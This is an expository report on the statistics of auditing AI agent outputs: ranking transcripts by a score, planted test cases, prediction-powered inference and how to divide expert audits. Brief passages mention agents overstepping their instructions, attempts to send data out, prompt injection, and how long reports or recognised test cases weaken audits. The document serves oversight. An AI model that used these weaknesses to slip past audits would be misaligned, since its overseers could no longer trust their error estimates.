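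These figures are somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same problems they used to measure the result. They also counted the invalid solutions from known labels and did not time any experts. For the company, cutting false alarms by 46% without missing more faults would raise the number of faults found in 1,000 audits from 139 to about 230.

### How much a better score adds at different budgets

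*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied both the quality of the score and the number of audits. Language models extracted facts from documents, such as which person founded which company, and the study compared these facts with an existing set of human-made labels. The audits were simulated by giving each "reviewed" fact its label from that set, so the study leaves out reviewers' mistakes.

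One model, Qwen3.5-27B, produced 8,696 facts that the researchers could check, of which 5,039 (58%) were wrong. The table shows how many wrong facts reviewers would find by starting with the most suspect. The row for random review is calculated from the error rate.

| How reviewers choose facts | 869 reviews (10%) | 1,739 reviews (20%) | 2,608 reviews (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 504 | 1,008 | 1,511 |
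| The model's own stated confidence | 791 | 1,521 | 2,212 |
| A second model's check against the document | 825 | 1,599 | 2,325 |
| A score trained on labeled facts | 859 | 1,681 | 2,441 |
| The trained score plus the second model's check | 858 | 1,697 | 2,489 |
| Perfect ranking | 869 | 1,739 | 2,608 |

Of the first 869 facts reviewed using the trained score, only ten were correct, so adding the second model's check could hardly improve the results. The check became useful as the number of reviews grew and reviewers reached less obvious cases. When reviewers had time for half the facts, they found 612 fewer errors with the trained score than they would have with a perfect ranking, and adding the check reduced this gap to 495. The improvement was larger on facts extracted by GPT-4.1, where the check reduced the gap from 316 to 136 when half the facts were reviewed.

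Lin and colleagues point out that a better ranking can find at most one more error for each review now spent on a correct item, provided that enough errors are left to find. That limit is 10 more errors for the trained score at the smallest budget and 861 for the company with 1,000 audits. A better score would therefore help the company much more than it did in this study, where most facts were wrong and even random review found many errors. A test by the researchers supports this. When they removed wrong facts until only 20% of the rest were wrong, the gain from the second model's check at the 10% budget rose from −1 to 22 errors for Qwen and from 9 to 56 for GPT-4.1.

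The trained score also had to learn from thousands of labeled facts, which the table doesn't show. A company without existing audit labels would have to start with one of the two methods listed above it in the table.

A company can also enlarge the pool that it scores without adding audits. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much this can help. If a score carries J bits of information about whether each output is worth auditing, and auditors check B of K scored outputs, the share of useful audits is at most about

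$$p + 0.59\sqrt{\frac{J K}{B}},$$

and of course never more than 1. The first term is what random audits achieve, and the second is the most that the score can add. The square root means that scoring four times as many outputs can at best double the second term. For the company, J is about 0.027 bits and the limit is 97%, far above the actual 14%, so the formula is no forecast. A yes-or-no flag gains nothing from a larger pool, since 14% of flags are right whether the company scores 100,000 transcripts or a million. A graded score gains only if a few outputs stand out far above the rest. You shows that for bell-shaped scores the benefit of more screening grows only logarithmically.

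A score can also help auditors decide whether anything is wrong, even if it can't identify which outputs are bad. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, simulated a platform that discriminated against women but gave the auditor doctored answers. The auditor compared those answers with what ordinary users saw, which required guessing each user's gender from a first name. If the guesses had been perfect, a single mismatch would have proved manipulation. They were right 94.2% of the time, so even a truthful platform would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and only a clear excess is evidence of manipulation. When the platform doctored only as many answers as it needed to pass the fairness test, the auditor detected this 70% of the time, using 127 comparisons out of a total budget of 750 queries. More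 accurate guesses or more comparisons raised the detection rate, though the benefit of further comparisons shrank after about 1,000.

### When the auditors find nothing

If a share p of outputs is faulty and auditors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one fault is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At a fault rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one fault is 63% with 100 random audits and 95% with 300. The same formula gives the "rule of three". The chance that n random audits find no faults at a fault rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If n random audits find no faults, the auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/n.

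This reassurance is limited. Suppose the company's experts audit 300 unflagged transcripts. Only 200 of the 94,250 are faulty, so there is a 53% chance that the experts find none. If they do find none, the rule of three puts the fault rate below 1%, which still allows for about 940 faulty transcripts, nearly five times the real number. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every fault in the transcripts they read. If they overlook half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

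The same arithmetic applies inside a long output when the auditor checks only part of it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a report with 2 false claims, of which a reviewer checks 5 claims at random. The reviewer finds neither false claim, and so passes the report, 22% of the time if it contains 10 claims and 88% of the time if it contains 80. Suppose that half of all reports contain no false claims and the other half contain two. A 10-claim report that passes is then 82% likely to be clean, but an 80-claim report that passes is only 53% likely to be, barely above the 50% chance before the check. To be 80% sure after a pass, the reviewer must check 5 claims in the short report and 40 in the long one. Simulated audits of reports assembled from labeled claims closely matched these figures. An agent that writes longer reports can therefore make a partial audit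 nearly worthless, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

### Planted test cases

To measure a detection rate, the company needs a set of known faults, and random audits find them slowly. At a fault rate of 1%, it would need about 5,000 audits to find 50. It could instead plant 50 transcripts with known faults in the monthly stream, without telling the auditors, and count how many the process catches.

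The score should flag about 40 of the 50 planted cases, but only about 7 will reach an expert, because the experts have time for 1,000 of the 5,750 flags. So the whole process catches at most 14% of faults, although the score catches 80%. The planted cases show at which step the other faults are missed. With only 50 cases, if the score flags 40, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The company also has to leave the planted cases out when it counts real faults.

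Anthropic used this method to compare people with its classifier. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), the company paid testers to work with the agent and injected dangerous commands into their sessions. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Both figures cover only the commands that Anthropic chose to inject. The programmer Simon Willison distinguishes an agent's accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files, from attacks in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A high detection rate for planted accidents would be weak evidence that a classifier can catch such attacks.

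Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones of the same kind, as METR warned about agents instructed to misbehave. In Anthropic's tests, the two-stage classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company, but 17% of the 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. Part of the difference may come from the kind of misbehaviour, but an overseer who had only the synthetic result would have expected a third as many misses. Reusing real faults from past audits makes the planted cases more realistic, but it leaves out every kind of fault that the process has never caught.

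A planted case also fails if the party under test recognises it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, work out the effect for a regulator who suspects that a company falsifies its answers to an audit. The regulator includes k questions whose true answers it already knows. If the company falsifies m of its n answers, and q is the chance that a planted question goes unrecognised, the regulator catches it with probability

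$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^k.$$

In one of their examples, a company needs to change only 2 of 400 answers to hide a small disparity between two groups. A hundred planted questions would then catch the company 39% of the time if it recognised none of them, and 22% of the time if it recognised half. If it recognised them all, no number of planted questions would help. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose that the company answer a much larger set of questions, while encryption keeps it from learning which ones the regulator will use. The company would have to falsify many more answers to hide the same disparity, so it would be more likely to alter a planted one.

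## How do a few audits correct an error rate measured by a biased score?

The company's score flags 5.75% of transcripts, although only 1% are faulty. If the company reported the flag rate as its error rate, it would overstate the problem almost sixfold. Scoring more transcripts wouldn't help, because the share of false alarms would stay the same.

The company could instead ignore the score and estimate the error rate by auditing 1,000 transcripts at random. This estimate is right on average, but a sample that should contain 10 faulty transcripts could easily contain 6 or 15. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is 0.31 percentage points, which is large compared with a true rate of 1%. Statisticians have ways to reduce this random error by combining the audits with the score, while using the audits to correct the score's bias.

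### Adding the average gap

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this and applied it to data from fields such as astronomy and genomics. For a simple average, it amounts to what *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the difference estimator. Let s be 1 for a transcript that the score flags and 0 for any other, and let y be 1 for a transcript that an audit finds faulty and 0 for a good one. Experts audit n transcripts at random, and N others have only a score. The estimate of the fault rate is

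$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (y_j - s_j).$$

The first term is the flag rate. The second is the average difference between the audit label and the score, where a missed fault counts as +1, a false alarm as −1, and agreement as 0.

Suppose the company audits 1,000 transcripts and finds 10 faulty ones, 8 of which the score had flagged. The score had also flagged 50 transcripts that were not faulty. The differences between the audit results and the score's flags add up to 2 − 50 = −48, or −4.8% of the sample. The score flagged 5.75% of the other 99,000 transcripts, so the estimated error rate is 5.75% − 4.8% = 0.95%.

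The method is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many random samples. If the true fault rate is p and the true flag rate is F, the first term is F on average. Because experts chose the audited transcripts at random, the second term is p − F on average, so the sum is p on average. The flag rate cancels out, so the method is unbiased however bad the score is.

The correction depends on how the company runs the audits. If experts audited only flagged transcripts, the gap would include the false alarms but none of the misses. Experts can audit some outputs more often than others, but then the formula needs an adjustment. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the scores must also be independent of the audited data. If a company rewrites its judge's instructions until they fit a set of audit labels, the gaps on those transcripts will be unusually small,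 and the company will need fresh audits to measure the real gaps. The auditors' mistakes also carry over into the estimate, so if they overlook half of all faults, it will settle on half the true rate.

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. Dorner and colleagues give the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y - s)}{n}.$$

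With 99,000 unaudited transcripts, the first part is tiny. The second part depends on how much the gap varies between transcripts. For the company, the variance of the gap is 0.049, because the score is wrong on 5.15% of transcripts. The variance of the audit label alone is 0.0099. The corrected estimate therefore has about five times the variance of one that ignores the score, and its standard error is 0.71 points instead of 0.31.

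The false alarms cause almost all of this. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains about 50 of them, but it could easily contain 43 or 57. If the sample also contains 10 faulty transcripts, the estimate would be 1.65% with 43 false alarms and 0.25% with 57. Simply counting the faulty transcripts would give 1% in both cases.

### Giving the score a weight

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight λ, which sets how much the score contributes. In a slightly rearranged form, the estimate becomes

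$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{audited}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar s_{\text{unaudited}} - \bar s_{\text{audited}}\big),$$

where a bar means an average. A weight of 0 gives the audits alone, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction above. The two flag rates in the brackets are equal on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance. The weight with the lowest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y, s)}{(1 + n/N)\,\operatorname{Var}(s)},$$

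where the covariance Cov(y, s) measures how far audit labels and flags rise and fall together. For the company, the best weight is about 0.14.

That number is how much to adjust the estimate for each extra flag when the audited sample happens to contain a larger share of flagged transcripts than the rest of the month's output. Such a sample probably contains slightly too many faulty transcripts as well, so the estimate should come down a little. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no scores, the right adjustment per extra flag is almost exactly the difference between the fault rates of flagged and unflagged transcripts. Those rates are 13.9% and 0.2%, which gives 0.137. The full correction subtracts a whole fault for every extra flag, which is about seven times too much.

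To express the benefit, Dorner and colleagues use the sample efficiency factor, which is the variance of the audits alone divided by the variance of the combined estimate. A factor of 2 means that an overseer without the score would need twice as many random audits to reach the same precision. With the best weight,

$$\text{factor} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between audit label and score. The factor approaches this limit as the number of scored outputs grows. The company's squared correlation is about 0.10, so its factor is about 1.11. Its 1,000 audits do the work of about 1,110, and the standard error falls from 0.31 to 0.30 points.

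Even this small gain is uncertain, because the company has to estimate the best weight from a sample with only about 8 flagged faults. *PPI++* claims that the weighted method is "essentially never worse" than audits alone, but with so few faults, an error in the weight could cancel out the 11% gain.

Auditors used this same score to find 14 times as many faulty transcripts. The next table compares the two uses at several fault rates.

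| Share of transcripts that are faulty | Faults found by auditing flags, relative to random audits | Sample efficiency factor for estimating the fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.8 times | 1.01 |
| 1% | 13.9 times | 1.11 |
| 10% | 6.4 times | 1.86 |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2.36 |

As faults become rarer, the score becomes more useful for finding them but less useful for counting them. An auditor looking for faults does far better with flagged transcripts, 14% of which are faulty, than with a pool in which 1% are. But flags help little with counting, because it is still very uncertain whether a flagged transcript is faulty. Knowing all the flags removes only a tenth of the variance in the audit labels. An overseer whose score is good at finding faults therefore shouldn't assume that it makes the estimate of the monthly error rate any more precise.

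### Correcting with the score's error rates

Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they usually solve it differently. If d is the detection rate and α the false alarm rate, the flag rate is F = pd + (1 − p)α. Solving for the fault rate gives

$$p = \frac{F - \alpha}{d - \alpha}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. With the company's true rates, it gives (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or exactly 1%. But the company has to estimate d and α from its audits. If 1,000 audits produced an estimated false alarm rate of 5.7% instead of 5%, which would be an ordinary sampling error, the formula would give 0.07%. If the estimate were 4.3%, it would give 1.9%.

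An error in the detection rate matters much less than an error in the false alarm rate. If the company believed that its score caught 90% of faults when it actually caught 80%, the estimate would move only from 1% to 0.88%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule for a related method. If p is the fault rate, errors in the detection rate and the false alarm rate affect the estimate in the ratio p to 1 − p. At a fault rate of 1%, being one point off on the false alarm rate therefore shifts the estimate 99 times as much as being one point off on the detection rate.

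The table applies the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues to the company, with a formula from Shen and colleagues for the last row.

| Method, with 1,000 random audits | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent number of audits without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 0.31 | 1,000 |
| Full correction by the average gap | 0.71 | about 200 |
| Weighted correction | 0.30 | about 1,110 |
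| Correction by estimated error rates | 0.93 | about 110 |
| Error rates already known exactly, combined with the audits | 0.09 | about 11,200 |

Chen and colleagues prove that correcting by estimated error rates has a higher variance than even the unweighted gap method, unless the judge is perfect. One reason is that the formula uses the audits only to estimate the score's error rates, and leaves out the most direct evidence in the sample, that 10 of the 1,000 transcripts were faulty. Maximum likelihood, which estimates p, d and α jointly from all the data, uses this evidence and does as well as the weighted correction in large samples.

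They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot answers, so the audits here were ordinary users' preferences rather than expert checks. Two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the votes in contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The researchers used a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, to correct for the judges' errors. They repeated the split 1,000 times and built intervals meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the intervals built from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate.

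The weighted correction gave reliable intervals with an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those from the unweighted correction were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. The intervals based on error rates were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which ruled out almost nothing. However, the standard formula would give a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 from the 41 to 49 votes alone. The judges were weak and there were few votes to set the weight, so using the judges may have been slightly worse than leaving them out.

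### Reusing error rates from other audits

The last row of the table shows why people still use error rates. If the company already knew d and α exactly, its 1,000 audits would be worth about 11,200 audits. The company might hope to learn d and α once, from a large set of past audits, and apply them to every new version of its agents.

The formula can give a wrong estimate if the rates change. Suppose a new version writes transcripts in a style that raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 6%, while the fault rate stays at 1%. The flag rate rises to 6.74%, and with the old rates the formula gives (6.74 − 5)/75, or 2.3%. The calculated standard error would be only about 0.1 percentage points, so the company would confidently report that the fault rate had more than doubled when it had not changed.

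Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two judges graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The benchmark's answer key took the place of an audit. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 11.5 to 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that false gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, so no single pair of error rates could fit both models.

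Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but left intervals about 100 points wide or more. The weighted correction got the direction right but put the difference at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. This is surprising, since a judge whose scores carry little information should get a weight near zero, which would leave the estimate close to one based on the audits alone. The labeled questions may not have been representative of the rest, a problem that Fiedler warns the usual checks can miss. In mathematics, where the judges were better and the two models almost equal, the weighted correction came within about a point of the true difference, while using shared error rates still gave Qwen a false lead of 6 to 9 points.

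Reusing audits from another model is also a problem for the weighted correction. Fiedler shows that if the audits come from a different model, and the judge's error rates are the same for both, the estimate is unbiased only when the weight is 1/(d − α), which turns the method into the correction by error rates. For the company, that weight would be 1.33 instead of 0.14, so any change in the score's behaviour would be magnified by a third in the estimate. Each model, and each substantially new version, needs its own audits.

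Shen and colleagues use the available audits to set plausible ranges for d and α, then choose the most likely fault rate with both rates held inside those ranges. The resulting estimate is slightly biased but less noisy. On existing datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that set no ranges, roughly as much as 10% more audits would. When they also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the best competing method. The gains were largest where labels were scarce.

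### The factor-of-two limit

For yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen audits, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased way of combining the two is more precise than the weighted correction with the best weight. The three unknowns are the fault rate and the score's two error rates. A standard result in statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate in such a problem, and the weighted correction reaches that minimum. For any unbiased method, the factor therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), however many outputs the company scores.

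Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half, and the factor at most 2, if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are good. Dorner and colleagues had in mind new, highly capable models graded by an older judge, but the condition also covers ordinary monitoring for rare faults. The company's score misclassifies 5,150 transcripts a month and the agents produce only 1,000 faulty ones, so the limit applies.

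For yes-or-no scores, the proof uses calculus to find the error rates with the highest correlation. A shorter argument, which Dorner and colleagues use for graded scores, makes the reason easier to see:

1. Convert each score into q, the true probability that an output with that score is good. The uncertainty that remains about the output, measured as a variance, is q(1 − q).
2. Imagine a judge that gives the verdict "good" with probability q. It is wrong if the output is good and it answers "bad", or the reverse, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). The remaining variance is therefore half the judge's error rate.
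3. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the model, its error rate is at least p, the share of bad outputs. The remaining variance is then at least p/2.
4. Without any score, the variance is p(1 − p), which is less than p. At least half of it therefore remains, and the audits still have to deal with that half.

The best judge that the theorem allows would catch every fault and raise an equal number of false alarms. At the company, it would flag all 1,000 faulty transcripts and 1,000 good ones, and the factor would be 1.98. Most judges that meet the condition do far worse. Dorner and colleagues show that on yes-or-no questions the factor can never exceed 1.125 if the model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus others. In the earlier example, where the judge has 80 right answers and the model has 85, the factor is about 1.01. A high agreement rate does not guarantee a factor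 above 1, since for any rate from 50% up to just below 100% there is a judge whose factor is exactly 1.

Real judges have mostly stayed under the limit of 2. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor on MMLU, using the answer key in place of an expert. It was below 2, often well below, for every pairing except those in which a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with votes from human experts, GPT-4's factor came close to 2 when it judged some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest. All these figures are upper bounds that assume unlimited scored outputs and a perfectly chosen weight. The earlier studies of corrected judges that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely reported a gain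 above 50%.

A graded score can do somewhat better than a yes-or-no one because it preserves the judge's uncertainty. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each MMLU answer, every factor rose. The factor stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 but slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was only about 5% less accurate than the judge. For graded scores, they prove the factor-of-two limit only for the weighted correction, so a different unbiased method might exceed it.

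The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the factor can be as high as 2/ε. The two-stage check with the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode would miss 170 of the company's faulty transcripts and flag 396 good ones. Those 566 mistakes, compared with the model's 1,000, raise the limit to about 3.5, and the actual factor would be about 2.3. The second stage removes false alarms, which helped auditors find more faults and would also make the score useful for counting them.

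Reducing the variance by a factor of less than 2 can still be worthwhile when the score is cheap. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the weighted correction on product searches, estimating what share of the top four results were relevant. With human labels for only 30 searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 more searches lowered it to 3.50, which reduced the variance by a factor of about 1.6, and cost $946. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku reduced the variance by a factor of about 1.3 for $79.

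Most of that money was unnecessary. Divekar found that 3,000 judged searches gave almost the same precision as 60,000, because the remaining noise came from the 30 labels. At the same price per search, 3,000 verdicts from Sonnet would cost about $47 and save labeling about 18 searches. In a working search system, Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 model verdicts to rank three versions. The uncorrected verdicts overrated all three and couldn't separate them. The corrected estimates produced a clear ranking, which a live test with customers confirmed.

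## Which outputs should experts audit, and which can be left to the score?

If the company's experts audit only flagged transcripts, they find as many faults as they can but learn nothing about the 94,250 transcripts that the score passed. Which transcripts they should audit depends on the purpose. To find faults, they should read the most suspect transcripts. To estimate the fault rate, they should concentrate on transcripts where the score leaves the most doubt about whether there is a fault. To find faults that the score misses, they need a random sample, because the score can't be used to locate them.

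The outputs most likely to be faulty can differ from those whose verdict is most uncertain. Suppose a score gives each transcript a well-calibrated probability of being faulty. An expert looking for faults would start with the transcripts at 95%. An expert estimating the fault rate would learn most from transcripts near 50%, and no more from one at 95% than from one at 5%, because both verdicts are almost known beforehand. This conflict doesn't arise at the company, because its score only sorts transcripts into flagged and unflagged. About 14% of flagged transcripts are faulty, compared with 0.2% of unflagged ones, so the flagged transcripts are both more suspect and more uncertain.

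The table shows what the company would achieve with different ways of dividing 1,000 audits between flagged and unflagged transcripts, if it chose at random within each group. For the last column, suppose 300 of the unflagged transcripts contain a new kind of fault that the score never flags.

| Audits of flagged transcripts | Faults found | Sample efficiency factor | Chance of finding the new fault |
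|---|---|---|---|
| 58 (a random sample of everything) | 10 | 1.11 | 95% |
| 315 | 45 | 2.5 | 89% |
| 500 | 71 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 900 | 125 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 139 | no estimate possible | 0% |

An even split finds about half as many faults as auditing only flagged outputs, but it gives a good estimate and a good chance of noticing the new fault. If the company audits 900 flagged outputs, its estimate is worse than if it had ignored the score and audited at random.

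### Dividing audits between flagged and unflagged outputs

Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling. The company audits a random sample from each group and weights each group's fault rate by the group's size. If experts find 44 faults in 315 flagged transcripts and 1 in 685 unflagged ones, the estimate is

$$5.75\% \times \frac{44}{315} + 94.25\% \times \frac{1}{685} = 0.94\%.$$

The estimate is most precise when each group's share of the audits is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its audit labels, √(q(1 − q)), where q is the group's fault rate. This product is 5,750 × 0.346, or about 1,990, for the flagged transcripts and 94,250 × 0.046, or about 4,340, for the unflagged ones. The flagged transcripts should therefore get 1,990/6,330, or about 31%, of the audits, though they make up less than 6% of the output. This allocation lowers the standard error to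 0.20 percentage points, from 0.31 with random audits alone, and raises the factor to about 2.5.

This doesn't contradict the factor-of-two limit, which assumes that experts audit a random sample of outputs. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains only about 58 flagged ones, although flagged transcripts contain 80% of the faults. The limit applies to what a score can add after the random sample is drawn, but here experts also use the score to choose which outputs to audit.

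The company doesn't need to know its error rates well to get most of the benefit. Giving flagged transcripts anywhere from 15% to 50% of the audits yields a factor above 2. The weak point is the unflagged group, where each fault experts find adds 0.14 points to the estimate, compared with 0.02 points in the flagged group. In about 23% of months, the audits of 685 unflagged transcripts would find no faults. The estimate would then be around 0.8%, and the company might wrongly conclude that its score misses nothing.

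### Auditing each output with its own probability

Many scores are graded, so outputs don't fall into two neat groups. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to choose audits in this case and how much to spend on them. Each output gets its own probability π of an audit, and the estimate from T scored outputs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t + (y_t - s_t)\,\frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}\right),$$

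where s is the score, y the audit label, and ξ is 1 if an expert audits the output and 0 if not. Dividing by π corrects for the uneven sampling. If an output had a 1 in 20 chance of an audit, the gap between its label and its score counts 20 times, because it also represents the outputs like it that nobody audited. The estimate is unbiased as long as the overseer knows every π and none of them is zero.

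The best probability π of auditing an output is proportional to √u, where u is the expected squared error of the score on that output. The output adds u/π to the variance of the estimate, so raising π slightly reduces the variance at a rate of u/π². If this rate were higher for one output than for another, the overseer could improve the estimate by moving audit effort towards the first, so the best allocation makes the rate the same for all outputs. An output with four times the expected squared error should therefore get twice the chance of an audit. If the rule gives a probability above 1, experts always audit that output.

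To apply the rule, the company should first replace its flags with probabilities, 13.9% for a flagged transcript and 0.2% for an unflagged one. If q is a transcript's probability, the expected squared error is q(1 − q), and its square root is again 0.346 for flagged transcripts and 0.046 for unflagged ones. A flagged transcript gets a 5.5% chance of an audit and an unflagged one a 0.7% chance, which divides the 1,000 audits as before.

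### When the score isn't worth using

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give the best rate for an overseer who audits every output with the same probability. Let c_s be the cost of scoring an output, c_a the cost of an audit, and MSE the mean squared gap between score and audit label. Then

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_a}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\operatorname{Var}(y)-\text{MSE}}} \qquad \text{if} \qquad \text{MSE} < \frac{c_a}{c_a+c_s}\operatorname{Var}(y).$$

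If the condition fails, the overseer should spend the whole budget on audits and leave the score out of the estimate. The company's raw flags fail the condition at any price because their mean squared gap (0.0515) exceeds the variance of the audit label (0.0099). Converting the flags into probabilities reduces the gap to 0.0089, and the score is then worth using if it costs less than about 11% as much as an audit.

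Suppose scoring a transcript costs a thousandth as much as auditing one. The formula then gives an audit rate of about 9%, so a company that audits 1,000 transcripts needs to score about 10,700. Scoring the other 89,300 would hardly improve the estimate, though the company still needs those scores to find faults.

### Results on real data

In their main test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The expensive rater, which did the audits, was the majority verdict of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than a person. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. With targeted audits, they brought the typical error down to 5 points on about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required. Auditing at a fixed rate did nearly as well, so most of the saving came from combining the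 two raters rather than from targeting.

Targeting helped more when the researchers kept only the quarter of comparisons where Gemma's certainty was highest and the quarter where it was lowest, a set they built to suit the method. On a third dataset, which used human labels of whether an answer was correct and supported by its source, targeting again improved little on the fixed rate.

To choose audits well, an overseer has to know where the score is likely to be wrong, but learning this requires audits. In the Chatbot Arena test, the researchers avoided this problem by taking the settings from comparisons between other models. When they instead labeled the first 200 examples in full to learn the settings, the gains were smaller. At the company, 200 random audits would contain about two faulty transcripts, far too few to learn from.

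The company could instead use last month's audits to decide what to audit this month. Old error rates can bias an estimate if the company uses them to correct it, but not if it uses them only to choose audits, because the formula divides by the probabilities that the company actually used. Poor choices only make the estimate less precise. The worst mistake is to give a very low probability of being audited to outputs on which the score is often wrong, because each error that experts find there is divided by that probability and so changes the estimate a lot.

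Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found a clearer benefit. They estimated the average loss of Llama 2 models on four text-classification datasets, using the datasets' own labels in place of audits. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the right answer. A second model, which had seen only a few labeled examples, predicted where the loss would be large, and the researchers sampled those cases more often. This reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, across datasets, models and budgets of up to 400 labels.

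The method did badly in one case, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels in the dataset. A wrong label probably does the most damage on an easy example, because an easy example is unlikely to be selected and so gets a large weight when it is. An auditor's mistake on a transcript that looked safe would distort the company's estimate in the same way.

### Where targeting did no better than random sampling

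Three other studies found little or no advantage in choosing which outputs people should label, but none of them estimated a fault rate.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined how social scientists use language models to label texts for testing hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Across 37 labeling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses, it compared three ways of picking texts for human labels: at random, by the model's lowest stated confidence, and with a second model that predicted labeling errors. The selection method made little difference, and how researchers used the labels mattered much more. When researchers mixed 100 or more human labels with uncorrected model labels, they found an effect in 30% to 38% of cases where the true labels showed none. When they used 100 human labels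 alone, they did so in around 10% of such cases.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tested four strategies for picking the 500 most useful comments to label, and none reliably beat random picks. Choosing the most uncertain comments usually did slightly better, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a language model had already narrowed 278,000 comments to the 26,000 about immigration, so much of the selection was done in advance. Hakimi and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for an unfiltered pool, which is closer to what the company has, as 99% of its transcripts are good.

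The third study, Lail's *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), suggests one reason targeting fails. A model judge read descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice and predicted how each would land. The judge's stated confidence was about 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and less than 1 when it contained a weak hint, although its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Sending the dice with the lowest stated confidence for further labels did no better than picking dice at random.

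Lail also separates a judge's ignorance from real disagreement among experts. If experts are evenly split on an output, a good judge will be uncertain about it however many labels it gets. On 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, choosing which pairs to label by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far worked about as well. These methods were tested on predicting the spread of opinion on each pair. When estimating an overall fault rate, disputed outputs do deserve extra audits, because their labels vary the most.

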